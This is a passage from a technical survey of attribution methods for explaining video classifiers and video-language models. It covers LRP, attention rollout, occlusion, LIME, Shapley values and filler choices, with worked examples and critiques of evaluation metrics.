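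The same group pointed out a problem with class activation maps in *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (2019). Actions that look alike share most of their last-layer features, so their maps highlight the same regions. On one clip, the maps for "playing tennis" and "playing badminton" could look almost identical, so they would not show why the model chose tennis over badminton.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

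Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score for one label and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, give the basic rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ] × Rⱼ

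Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, aᵢ is the output of unit i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting them. The sum over h covers all the lower units. For each upper unit the fractions add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation rule.

For example, a layer might have three lower units, which respond to court lines, a racket and a raised arm, and two upper units, A and B, with relevances of 9 and 2.

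| Lower unit | Output | Weight to A | Weight to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court lines | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Racket | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Raised arm | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The lines contribute 4 × 1 = 4 to A and the racket contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so they get four sixths and two sixths of A's relevance of 9. The racket and the arm each contribute 2 to B, so they share its relevance equally. The lower units' relevance adds up to 11, the same as the upper units'.

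Negative weights make the basic rule unstable. If the lines contributed 4 to A and the racket −3, the total would be 1, and A's relevance of 9 would become 36 for the lines and −27 for the racket. Fan and colleagues therefore use only the positive weights. This reduces noise, but the map no longer shows evidence against the label. Other kinds of layer need their own rules. For instance, a layer that keeps the largest of several values passes all the relevance to the unit that supplied that value.

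An ordinary LRP map can highlight features that support many labels. To remove these features, Fan and colleagues use a contrastive variant from earlier work on images. They run LRP twice, reversing the signs of the label's final weights the second time so that relevance flows to features that count against the label. They then subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero.

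Suppose the first run gives the lines 6, the racket 4 and the arm 1, as in the table, and the second gives them 5, 2 and 4. The contrastive scores are 1, 2 and 0, so the racket now scores highest instead of the lines. This helps show what distinguishes tennis from other labels. But a court that supports tennis and several other sports could fade from the map even though the classifier relies on it, so an auditor looking for shortcuts should keep the ordinary map too.

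Fan and colleagues used the contrastive variant to measure how many frames convolutional networks rely on. Their networks make a prediction at each frame and average the results. For each prediction, the researchers found the shortest run of frames that held 97.5% of the relevance. In a 16-frame I3D, this run averaged 6.6 frames on Kinetics-400 and 8.2 on Something-Something v2. To check this, they limited each prediction to a window of frames and filled the rest of the clip with copies of the frames at the window's edges. Accuracy stopped improving once the window reached about eight frames on Kinetics-400 and ten on Something-Something v2, close to the LRP averages.

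Across 15 such networks, the length of the run did not correlate with accuracy, and it did not reliably separate the actions that people need motion to recognise from those they don't. A network can use eight frames only as separate views of the court, without using the motion between them.

LRP has a weakness in principle because its scores depend on how a network computes its output, not only on what the output is. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that give the same output for every input. For the inputs 3 and 1, LRP's basic rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other, while integrated gradients gives the same scores in both. Two classifiers that label every clip identically could therefore have different LRP maps, and an auditor might flag a shortcut in only one of them.

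### Attention rollout

In each layer of a transformer, every token takes in information from the others according to its attention weights, which add up to one. A layer usually has several sets of these weights, called heads. The weights in a single layer only partly show where information came from, because by the second layer each token already contains information from others.

Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines the weights of all the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual form:

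Â⁽ˡ⁾ = ½Ā⁽ˡ⁾ + ½I

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ × … × Â⁽²⁾ × Â⁽¹⁾

Ā⁽ˡ⁾ is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents what each token keeps of its own previous state. L is the number of layers. The model computes the label from the classification token, and that token's row of R has one score for each token in the clip.

Multiplying the tables includes the effect of indirect routes. Suppose a player token gives a court token a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and the classification token gives the player token a weight of 0.4 in the second. After halving, this route adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the court token's score, even if the classification token never attends to the court token directly.

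Rollout needs only one forward pass, but its scores don't depend on the label, which is a serious drawback for finding shortcuts. The map is the same for "playing tennis" and "playing badminton", and it can't show whether the court raised or lowered either score. Rollout also assumes by convention that each layer keeps half of a token's previous state, though a real layer may keep much more or much less. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal states develop.

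Rollout also transfers poorly to models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to such a model and found large false peaks at the last two patches of the image, probably because each token in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so information collects at the end. Ordinary rollout would also skip any layers without full attention, which make up three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B.

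### STAA

*STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024), short for spatio-temporal attention attribution, uses attention from the final layer only. It averages the attention weights over the heads to score each patch, then averages over the patches in each frame to give a temporal profile. The patch scores and the temporal profile both come from the forward pass that produces the label.

The raw maps flickered from frame to frame and spread over the whole picture, so Wang and Liu's enhanced version sets every score below a threshold to zero. The threshold for frame t is θₜ = μₜ + λσₜ, where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the frame's scores and λ is 1.

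Both versions were tested on TimeSformer with 12,000 videos from Kinetics-400 and compared with SHAP and LIME, which hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, eight time segments | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME, single frames | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA, raw | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
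| STAA, enhanced | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

The system is clearly faster. In a separate test on a video stream, it took 100 to 150 milliseconds to process and explain a batch of eight frames.

The quality scores are much harder to interpret. Faithfulness is supposed to measure how much the prediction changes when the highlighted regions are hidden, and Wang and Liu read a high value as a large change. But their printed formula is one minus the average change, so a high value means a small one. If they computed the scores with that formula, hiding the regions highlighted by the enhanced version changed the prediction by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.81 for the raw version, and the ranking should be reversed.

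Monotonicity measures whether the prediction score keeps falling as more of the highlighted regions are hidden. Hiding more of a clip usually lowers the score no matter which regions are hidden, so a high value is weak evidence that a map is accurate. The negative values for SHAP and LIME are odd, and LIME also ran on a different model, an image transformer that takes single frames. The study shows that STAA is fast, but not that its maps are more accurate.

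### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers in language processing had already argued over this in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Shuffling a trained network's attention weights often changed its prediction very little, and Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if a network can reach the same answer while attending to different words, the original weights can't be *the* reason for the answer.

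Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights substituted for a single example don't belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed stricter tests of whether attention explains a network's predictions. One test fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the network. On some datasets this barely lowered accuracy, so attention could hardly have explained the predictions there. Another trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. When the weights were then used to guide a simpler network, the original ones worked better than those from the imitations, which suggests that the original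 weights contained information about the task.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both say that the usefulness of attention weights should be tested for each model and task. Video transformers call for more caution than the networks those papers studied, because they have many layers and a token in a late layer already mixes information from other tokens. A final-layer token at the position of the court may contain information about the player, so a high STAA score there doesn't necessarily mean that the court mattered. An attention weight also determines only how much the model takes from a token, not what information it takes or which label that information supports.

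An attention map is still a cheap way to find candidates for the editing tests.

### Why the maps don't show whether motion was used

A map that highlights the player, the court or both doesn't show whether the classifier used motion. A racket can score highly for its shape or its swing, and the court can score highly for its appearance or for its movement across the picture when the camera follows the ball.

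Even a perfectly computed map can fail to show whether a classifier detects motion or only the presence of an object. For example, suppose a two-frame clip shows a racket on the left in the first frame and on the right in the second. The clip has four values, one for each side of each frame, and each is 1 if the racket is there and 0 if not. Classifier P adds all four values, so it responds to a racket on either side in either frame. Classifier Q multiplies the value for the left of frame one by the value for the right of frame two and doubles the result, so it responds only to a racket moving from left to right.

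Both classifiers output 2 for this clip. With an empty baseline, integrated gradients also gives them the same map, with a score of 1 for the racket in each frame and 0 elsewhere. But if the clip is played backwards, P still outputs 2 and Q outputs 0, which shows that P ignores motion and Q depends on it entirely.

Mänttäri and colleagues ran the same test on a real network, I3D, by reversing the clips and measuring its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. On Something-Something v2, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.09. Some of that drop is correct behaviour, since moving an object to the left becomes moving it to the right when the clip is reversed. On KTH, a dataset of six simple actions such as boxing and jogging, the score fell only from 0.86 to 0.80.

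In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to separate motion from appearance in a map made with a form of LRP. They repeated each frame to fill a whole clip, computed a map for each frozen clip and subtracted those maps from the original. In a clip of a tennis serve, the original map marked the lawn and a building as well as the player. After subtraction, the ball and the player's upper body stood out.

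But freezing the frames changed the network's predictions. For a clip of someone doing pull-ups, the network classified the four reported frozen frames as wall push-ups, a golf swing and, twice, a weightlifting move. The subtraction therefore compares maps for quite different predictions, so the difference isn't simply the contribution of motion.

The group's 2020 study used a simpler filter, which keeps only the parts of a map where the score changes sharply from frame to frame. On C3D and UCF101, it kept 10.5% of the relevance in the LRP-type maps and 2.6% in the Grad-CAM maps. Hiley and colleagues concluded that the network relied heavily on static context. That may be true, but the filter would produce small numbers regardless, because it kept only changes of more than four standard deviations, and at most about 6% of any set of numbers can be that far above the average. A Grad-CAM map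 with two time steps also has little room to change.

In the same study, the regions marked by the LRP-type maps and the Grad-CAM maps overlapped by 36.6% on the same network and clips. The overlap between the LRP-type maps and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that ignores negative signals, was 2.8%. An auditor who computed only one of these maps would not know how much the result depended on the method.

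Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, learn two masks for each clip instead of a single map, one for the regions that must stay sharp and one for the frames that must stay in place. Their method replaces each remaining frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which removes the movement between kept frames. They point out that a classifier can recognise "put down plate" from the plate or from the downward movement. A classifier that relies on the plate fails when a hand covers it, while one that relies on the movement fails when someone lowers something else.

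Vasu and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on kitchen videos. For clips that it labelled "wash", the second mask kept on average 0.8 of the eight frames, while the classifier remained about 90% confident. The classifier seems to need almost no movement to recognise washing, and may be relying on the sink. The two masks aren't fully independent, since each responded to the other's target about as strongly as to its own. The team therefore calls "wash" only a candidate shortcut, to be confirmed by editing the videos.

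## Computing maps by removing frames and regions

Removal methods hide part of a clip, run the model again and measure how the output changes. The basic versions need only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use them on an online service that returns a score for each label. But video is repetitive, so hiding one part often leaves the same evidence visible elsewhere. The model also needs a complete input, so the hidden part has to be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement changes the map.

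### Occlusion and repeated evidence

Occlusion hides one part at a time. If F(x) is the model's score for a label on clip x, part i gets the score

sᵢ = F(x) − F(x without part i)

Researchers slide a grey patch across an image. For video, they extend the patch into a box that covers the same area in several consecutive frames.

Suppose ten of the tennis clip's 16 frames show the court and the other six are close-ups of the crowd. The classifier gives "playing tennis" a score of 0.95 if it receives at least one court frame and 0.05 if it receives none. Hiding any single frame leaves the score at 0.95, so occlusion gives every frame an attribution of zero. The map is blank, even though hiding all ten court frames together would lower the score to 0.05.

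### Random masks and the local linear model

Hiding several parts at once can reveal evidence that occlusion misses. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) describes two widely used methods that do this, RISE and LIME. Both hide about half the parts at random, record the model's score and repeat many times.

RISE scores each part by averaging the model's output over the masked clips where that part was visible. The masks come from a coarse grid, enlarged so that the edges are soft. Since the outputs are probabilities, every part gets a positive score, even one that doesn't affect the output, so only the differences between scores matter. The map also can't separately show which parts lower the label's probability.

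LIME fits a simple formula to the same kind of data:

F ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, b is a constant, and the fitted weight wᵢ is the part's score. A negative weight means the part lowered the output. The formula adds up separate effects, so it can't represent an output that depends on the court and the player being visible together.

Random masks don't necessarily solve the problem of the ten court frames. If each frame has an even chance of being hidden, all ten are hidden together in one mask out of 1,024 on average. A set of 1,000 masks would include about one such case, so both maps would again be almost blank. Masking larger parts helps more, because if one part covers the court in every frame, half the masks hide the court completely.

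### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a frame's effect over all the orders in which the frames could be added to an empty clip. For a clip of n frames, frame i gets

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other frames, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of frames in S. The last bracketed term is the change in the score from adding frame i to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the frames in which exactly the frames in S come before i.

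For example, take a clip with two nearly identical frames of the court, A and B, and a close-up of a racket, R. The classifier's scores for "playing tennis" are:

| Frames present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A, B, or both | 70% |
| R | 40% |
| R with A, B, or both | 82% |

Three frames can arrive in six orders. Each row below gives the number of percentage points that each frame adds when it arrives.

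| Order | A | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, R | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| A, R, B | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, R | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| B, R, A | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| R, A, B | 42 | 0 | 30 |
| R, B, A | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 27 | 18 |

When the parts are added in the order R, A, B, the racket (R) raises the score from 10% to 40%, court frame A raises it to 82%, and B adds nothing. Each part's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. The values add up to 72 points, the difference in score between the full clip and the empty one.

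Occlusion would give a different map from the Shapley values, which correctly assign the court 54 of the 72 points. Hiding A or B alone leaves the classifier's score at 82%, and hiding R lowers it to 70%, so the occlusion scores would be 0, 0 and 12. An auditor would conclude from these that the classifier relies only on the racket.

But frame-level Shapley values divide the court's credit among the frames that show it. If ten frames showed the court instead of two and the model otherwise behaved the same way, each court frame would get about 5.8 points and the racket frame 13.6. A temporal profile would peak at the racket, even though the court frames together account for 58 points. Wijayasingha (2026) objects to frame-level Shapley values for this reason, and *MoCKEFA* scores groups of similar frames instead.

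### Shapley values for frames

Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, applied the Shapley value to video frames. Their classifier accepts clips of different lengths, so they could remove a frame by leaving it out instead of replacing it with a filler. The classifier combines small networks, each trained on a different number of frames from one to eight, and gives each length equal weight. Exact Shapley values require the model's score for every possible set of frames, so they sampled the sets for longer clips.

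The researchers tested the method on Something-Something v2 with eight frames per clip. On average, four of the eight frames lowered the score for the correct label. When they removed the frames with the lowest values first, the network kept its accuracy with only two frames left. Removing four frames this way raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% for Grad-CAM and 7% for integrated gradients. These gains exaggerate how well the network could do with fewer frames, because the researchers needed the correct label to choose which frames to remove.

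Subtracting one label's Shapley values from another's, frame by frame, also helps explain a mistake. In one clip of a rolling battery, the early frames supported the network's wrong answer, that someone was pulling an object from left to right, while the frames in which the battery rolled supported the correct label.

The same calculation can include words as well as frames, as in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025).

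### Six methods compared

Gaya-Morey and colleagues break removal methods into separate choices, including how to divide the clip, how many parts to hide at once, what to replace them with and how to turn the model's outputs into scores. Two methods with different names may differ in only one of these choices.

The team adapted six methods to video. Four of them divided each clip into about 200 regions of similar colour that could span several frames, while RISE and occlusion used boxes. All six replaced the removed parts with a blurred copy of the clip. The results below are for TimeSformer.

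| Method | Hidden in each run | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest score on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About half the regions | 0.195 | 0.812 | 7 of 30 clips |
| RISE | About half the boxes | 0.228 | 0.754 | 10 of 30 |
| Kernel SHAP | A varying number of regions | 0.274 | 0.740 | 5 of 30 |
| Leave one out | One region | 0.328 | 0.718 | 13 of 30 |
| Occlusion | One box | 0.379 | 0.639 | 8 of 30 |
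| Keep only one | All regions but one | 0.502 | 0.592 | 6 of 30 |

The deletion test blurs the highest-scoring regions first and averages the model's confidence along the way. If the map is accurate, confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a fully blurred clip and restores the regions in the same order. LIME did best on both tests for all three networks in the study. But the tests used the same blur that was used to compute the maps, so the ranking might change if removed regions were filled in another way.

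Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear formula, as LIME does, but its masks hide varying numbers of regions. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that Kernel SHAP did worse than LIME because many of its masks hid more than half the clip. They give a similar reason for the poor results of keeping only one region. This is a problem because repeated evidence often shows up only when most of the clip is hidden, which is also when the filler distorts the input most.

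The last column counts how often the map's highest score fell inside a box that people had drawn around the person. A low count isn't necessarily a fault when the goal is to find shortcuts. On a clip of cricket bowling, several methods gave the wicket the highest score, which counts as a miss because the wicket is outside the box. If the network did rely on the wicket, those maps correctly showed what it used. Gaya-Morey and colleagues consider such tests better suited to comparing networks than to comparing attribution methods.

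### Masks that follow the motion

A fixed box can cover the court in one frame and a player in the next, especially if the camera moves. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) instead moves the mask with the content it covers. The method places small rectangles across the first frame and uses optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves between frames, to carry them through the clip. It then joins each moving mask to the three others whose motion is most similar, so a single mask can cover more of a person.

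Uchiyama and colleagues scored the maps by subtracting the deletion result from the insertion result. On UCF101, the moving masks scored 0.489 on one 3D convolutional network and 0.507 on another, while fixed boxes scored 0.424 and 0.419. Gaya-Morey and colleagues instead found that fixed boxes did better on deletion (0.34 against 0.40, where lower is better) and slightly worse on insertion (0.60 against 0.62). The studies used different networks, clips and settings, so neither approach is clearly better.

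Moving masks work especially poorly with cuts and with anything that enters after the first frame. They also cover the same object for as long as it can be tracked, so the map can show that a player mattered, for example, but not when.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient part

Instead of trying many masks and averaging, extremal perturbation searches for one mask that keeps as little of the clip as possible while preserving the label's score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, extended it from images to video. A mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame, and the masked clip is

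M · x + (1 − M) · blur(x)

For a chosen share v of the clip, the method searches for the mask that keeps this share and gives the highest score for the label. It repeats the search for several values of v and takes the smallest that keeps the score above a chosen level. The search uses gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals, which occlusion, RISE, LIME and the Shapley value don't need.

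An unrestricted search can find scattered specks that trigger the label even though the network would not normally rely on them. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the visible areas into compact blobs in space and time. On clips of people performing actions, the share of maps that peaked on the person rose from 47.6% to 56.7% for a 3D convolutional network. Without the penalty, the masks also tended to keep too much of the first and last frames.

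In examples from *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, a longer study by the same group, keeping just 5% of the clip visible could be enough for a high score. On UCF101, the visible part sometimes showed a background object rather than the person, such as the backboard in a basketball clip. This is good evidence that the backboard can be enough for a high score, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the player.

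Li and colleagues also compared two networks by the smallest share of the clip that kept the score from falling. On the action clips, this share averaged 17% for the 3D convolutional network and 28% for a recurrent network, which processes frames in order and carries a memory forward. They suggest that when only a small area of a frame is visible, the recurrent network's features for that frame are close to zero and have little influence. If so, part of the difference comes from the masking rather than from how much of an ordinary clip each network uses.

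### Freezing and reversing frames

Mänttäri and colleagues searched for the stretch of frames whose movement matters most. Their temporal mask has one value mₜ per frame, between 0 and 1. In the freezing version, the altered frame is

x′ₜ = (1 − mₜ) xₜ + mₜ x′ₜ₋₁

A frame stays the same when mₜ = 0 and becomes a copy of the frame before it in the altered video when mₜ = 1, so several 1s in a row freeze the picture. The method adjusts the mask by gradient descent to lower the label's score, with penalties for long or fragmented masks. A second version plays the masked stretch backwards, which changes the order of the frames but preserves their content and most of the movement.

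In a clip of someone clapping, freezing the masked stretch lowered the score of I3D, the 3D convolutional network in the study, from 0.999 to 0.026. Reversing the stretch left the score at 0.999, as one would expect, since clapping looks much the same in either direction. A recurrent network's score hardly changed in either test, moving from 0.996 to 0.997 when the stretch was frozen, so its score for this clip didn't depend on the movement that the mask removed.

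Mänttäri and colleagues then compared the two networks on 1,575 clips from 11 classes of Something-Something v2. The mask covered an average of 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the recurrent network. They conclude that I3D responds to shorter, more specific events. Repeated evidence could also contribute to the difference, because if a network can use the same evidence at several moments, its confidence drops only when the mask covers all of them.

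I3D's score was on average 0.20 higher when the stretch was reversed than when it was frozen. For the recurrent network, the difference was 0.08. The researchers take this as a sign that the recurrent network is relatively more sensitive to frame order. The evidence is weak, because the results varied widely between clips and the penalty on long masks often stopped the search before freezing had fully lowered the recurrent network's score.

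### The choice of filler

Grey or black frames remove the original picture completely, but clips in the training data rarely contain them, so a drop in the score may come from the missing evidence or from the strange input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how such replacements can systematically distort predictions, causing a model to misclassify an input even when the relevant features remain. The same distortion affects LIME and Shapley estimates made with these replacements. In early trials, Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that filling regions with a plain colour such as black disturbed the networks so much that they failed to recognise the action whichever region was hidden, so they used blur instead.

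Blur leaves more of the picture intact, but what remains may be enough for the classifier to work from. A blurred tennis court, for example, is still a large area of one colour. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found this trade-off in images, where the fillers that removed information most effectively also made the input unlike ordinary data soonest.

Filler pixels can also be estimated from their surroundings. For a faster version of their method, Uchiyama and colleagues replaced a uniform fill with values estimated from nearby patches. On one network, the share of maps that peaked on the person rose from 54.7% to 76.3%. The choice of filler can therefore greatly change where a map peaks, though this result doesn't prove the new maps were more accurate.

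A common way to remove a whole frame is to freeze the video, replacing the frame with a copy of a neighbouring one. The copy looks realistic and keeps the clip the same length, but it also keeps the scene. The map can therefore miss a model's reliance on a court that is always in view, as it can with a frozen baseline in integrated gradients. Price and Damen rejected freezing partly because earlier work had found that duplicated frames could cause uncharacteristic responses from a model.

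Interpolation, which generates a plausible frame from those on either side, can restore what the auditor removed. Wijayasingha gives the example of a hand and a ball. If the middle frame is missing, a good interpolation tool can work out where both should be and draw them there. The model then still receives the evidence, so the frame's score comes out too low. A low score would be correct if the model could have worked out the missing positions itself, but the auditor can't tell whether it could when an external tool does it instead.

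Wijayasingha also measured how much different fillers disturb a model. The test simplified each clip into runs of repeated frames, then removed one run at random, filled the gap and compared the model's internal features before and after. It used 3,783 clips from UCF101 with a 3D convolutional network and 1,044 from Something-Something v2 with V-JEPA, a video transformer. The table shows the change in features as Euclidean distance and KL divergence.

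| Filler | UCF101, distance | UCF101, divergence | Something-Something v2, distance | Something-Something v2, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous frame | 0.00877 | 0.04182 | 0.01174 | 0.01396 |
| Next frame | 0.00875 | 0.04164 | 0.01168 | 0.01321 |
| Half previous, half next | 0.00872 | 0.04137 | 0.01174 | 0.01369 |
| Previous and next, split at random | 0.00870 | 0.04124 | 0.01169 | 0.01354 |
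| Average of the results for previous and next | 0.00867 | 0.04116 | 0.01175 | 0.01400 |
| All-zero frames | 0.01212 | 0.08637 | 0.01425 | 0.01800 |

The five kinds of freezing gave almost the same results. All-zero frames changed the features more, with about twice the divergence on UCF101 and about 30% to 35% more on Something-Something v2. Wijayasingha concludes that freezing is the better filler, but these results show only that it disturbs the model less. A filler that removed nothing would produce zero divergence, and freezing produces little partly because it leaves so much of the evidence in place.

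Price and Damen left frames out instead of replacing them, which avoids fillers but requires a model that accepts clips of different lengths. Wijayasingha objects that building such a model for this purpose means explaining the new model instead of the original. The objection doesn't apply to models that already accept a variable number of frames, as many video-language models do, but dropping frames still changes the clip's timing.

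An auditor can repeat the test with a different filler to help check whether the filler itself lowered the score. If the score for "playing tennis" falls both when grey covers the court and when a realistic car park replaces it, the unnatural look of the grey is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Finding every set of frames that is enough

Another way to deal with repetition is to give up scoring frames one by one. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, looks for small sets of frames that each preserve the prediction without the rest. A set S is sufficient if

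[F(x) − F(S)] / F(x) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest relative drop the auditor will accept. The method repeatedly removes the frame whose loss hurts the score least, filling each gap with the nearest remaining frame before it. It then adds frames back, starting with the last one removed, until the score is high enough. To find another set, it excludes the frames already chosen and starts again.

Many clips contain several such sets of frames, with no frames in common. In a clip labelled "approaching something with your camera", two frames were enough, one with the object far away and one with it close. For "bending something until it breaks", V-JEPA 2 needed only one frame of an intact match and one of a broken match, so it could recognise the action without a frame that showed the bending.

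Wijayasingha also tested how quickly the model's confidence rises when frames are added from most to least important. For V-JEPA 2, the new method's ordering scored 0.783, compared with 0.591 for integrated gradients, 0.573 for sampled Shapley values and 0.572 for a random order. On all four models, the Shapley ordering was about as good as random. This may be because Shapley values split credit among similar frames, or because the sampling was too coarse. The test also favours the new method, which chooses frames by almost the same criterion.

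Occlusion gave 16 zeros on the tennis clip with ten court frames, but this search would return ten sets of one frame each. With only one frame left, the filler repeats it throughout the clip, so each result also tests the classifier on a single frame.

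## Attributing a video-language model's answer to frames and words

A classifier gives each label one score, and an attribution map explains that score. A video-language model generates its answer one token at a time and scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, so an auditor has to choose which score to explain. The attribution is also split among more inputs, because the answer depends on the question and any answer options as well as on the frames.

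### Which score to explain

For a multiple-choice question, the obvious score to explain is the one for an option's letter just before the model answers. The auditor can explain either the letter the model chose or the correct one. If the model answers B and the correct answer is A, a map for A shows what supported A, but not what led the model to B.

A free-text answer has no single score. One solution is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

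log P(answer) = Σₖ log P(token k | video, question, earlier tokens)

This sum also depends on how common the wording is, whatever the video shows. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of Italian descriptions of a video, one true and one with a small error. When the error concerned the timing of events, Qwen2.5-VL chose the true description 77% of the time if it answered with a letter. When full-sentence probabilities were compared instead, the true description was more probable only 43% of the time, worse than guessing. True descriptions containing the word "while" scored higher than the false ones 13% of the time with the video and 12% without it. A map for the sentence score would therefore partly explain the model's preference for certain wordings.

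### Frames and words as parts

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) applies Shapley values to models that take an image and text. It hides image and text tokens together, then compares the total Shapley values of the image tokens with those of the text tokens. The calculation uses only the model's output, so it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

In October 2025, Sam Pollard and Michael Wray extended this to video in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*. They treat each frame and each word of the question and answer options as one part. They black out frames, replace words with spaces, and attribute the score for the correct letter to the parts. Because the options are parts too, the map can show that a model relies on them.

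The study covers six models, released between 2022 and early 2025, and four datasets. It uses 50 questions from EgoSchema (three-minute first-person videos) and 60 each from HD-EPIC (videos filmed in kitchens), MVBench (clips averaging 16 seconds) and LVBench (videos averaging about an hour).

Pollard and Wray summarise each map with two measures. If φᵢ is the Shapley value of part i, the modality contribution of the video is

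MC(video) = Σ|φᵢ| over the frames / Σ|φᵢ| over all parts

The per-feature contribution uses averages instead of totals. If m is the mean of |φᵢ| within the video, the question or the options, then

PFC(video) = m(video) / [m(video) + m(question) + m(options)]

Each measure has one value for the video, one for the question and one for the options, and the three add up to 1. The table gives the video's values on two of the datasets.

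| Model | Frames | EgoSchema, MC | EgoSchema, PFC | HD-EPIC, MC | HD-EPIC, PFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The answer options usually received the most credit. On EgoSchema, their modality contribution was between 0.56 and 0.75 for the four newest models. Pollard and Wray treat one third as a balanced share and conclude that models under-use video. They make an exception for VideoLLaMA3, whose modality contribution from video was high, especially on LVBench. But its individual frames scored far lower than individual words.

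### Does a low score mean the video is under-used?

The per-feature contribution can't support that conclusion, because Shapley values split credit among similar frames. If n interchangeable frames together contribute v to the score, each gets v/n. With ten times as many frames, each gets a tenth as much, even if the video's total contribution is unchanged.

We can estimate the size of this effect for VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, where an average item has 180 frames, 24 question words and 109 option words. Dividing each modality's contribution by its number of frames or words gives 0.30/180 per frame, 0.14/24 per question word and 0.56/109 per option word. The per-frame figure is 0.13 of the sum of all three, close to the reported share of 0.14. With ten frames and the same total video contribution of 0.30, the share would have been 0.73.

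Each word's contribution also shrinks as the text gets longer. For LLaVA-Video, the answer options' modality contribution falls from 0.70 on EgoSchema to 0.52 on MVBench, while their per-feature contribution rises from 0.48 to 0.64. MVBench's options average 15 words in total, so each word gets a larger share.

The modality contribution passes this test because it adds up the frames' scores before comparing them with the text. But the video's share can still shrink as frames are added if the answer depends on frames and text together. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it has the options and at least one of n identical frames. If the frames and the options, counted as one part, are added in random order, a frame completes the combination only when the options come first, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The video's total share is therefore a half with one frame and a tenth with nine,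 even though the model always fails without the video.

Treating the whole video as one part and all the text as another avoids this problem. With only two parts, the Shapley value needs four forward passes:

φ(video) = ½[F(video) − F(nothing)] + ½[F(video and text) − F(text)]

In the example, the video now gets half of the attribution regardless of the number of frames. The auditor learns how much the video mattered, but not which frames mattered.

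The modality contribution can also be too high, because it ignores signs. If 90 frames raise the score by 0.01 each and 90 lower it by 0.01 each, their effects cancel, but the measure adds their sizes to get 1.8. Errors in the estimates also add up instead of cancelling. Pollard and Wray used 5,000 samples per question, a number they chose by testing FrozenBiLM with its ten frames. Estimates for 180 frames are probably noisier, which may explain some of VideoLLaMA3's high contribution but is unlikely to explain all of it, since LongVA had a low one with 128 frames.

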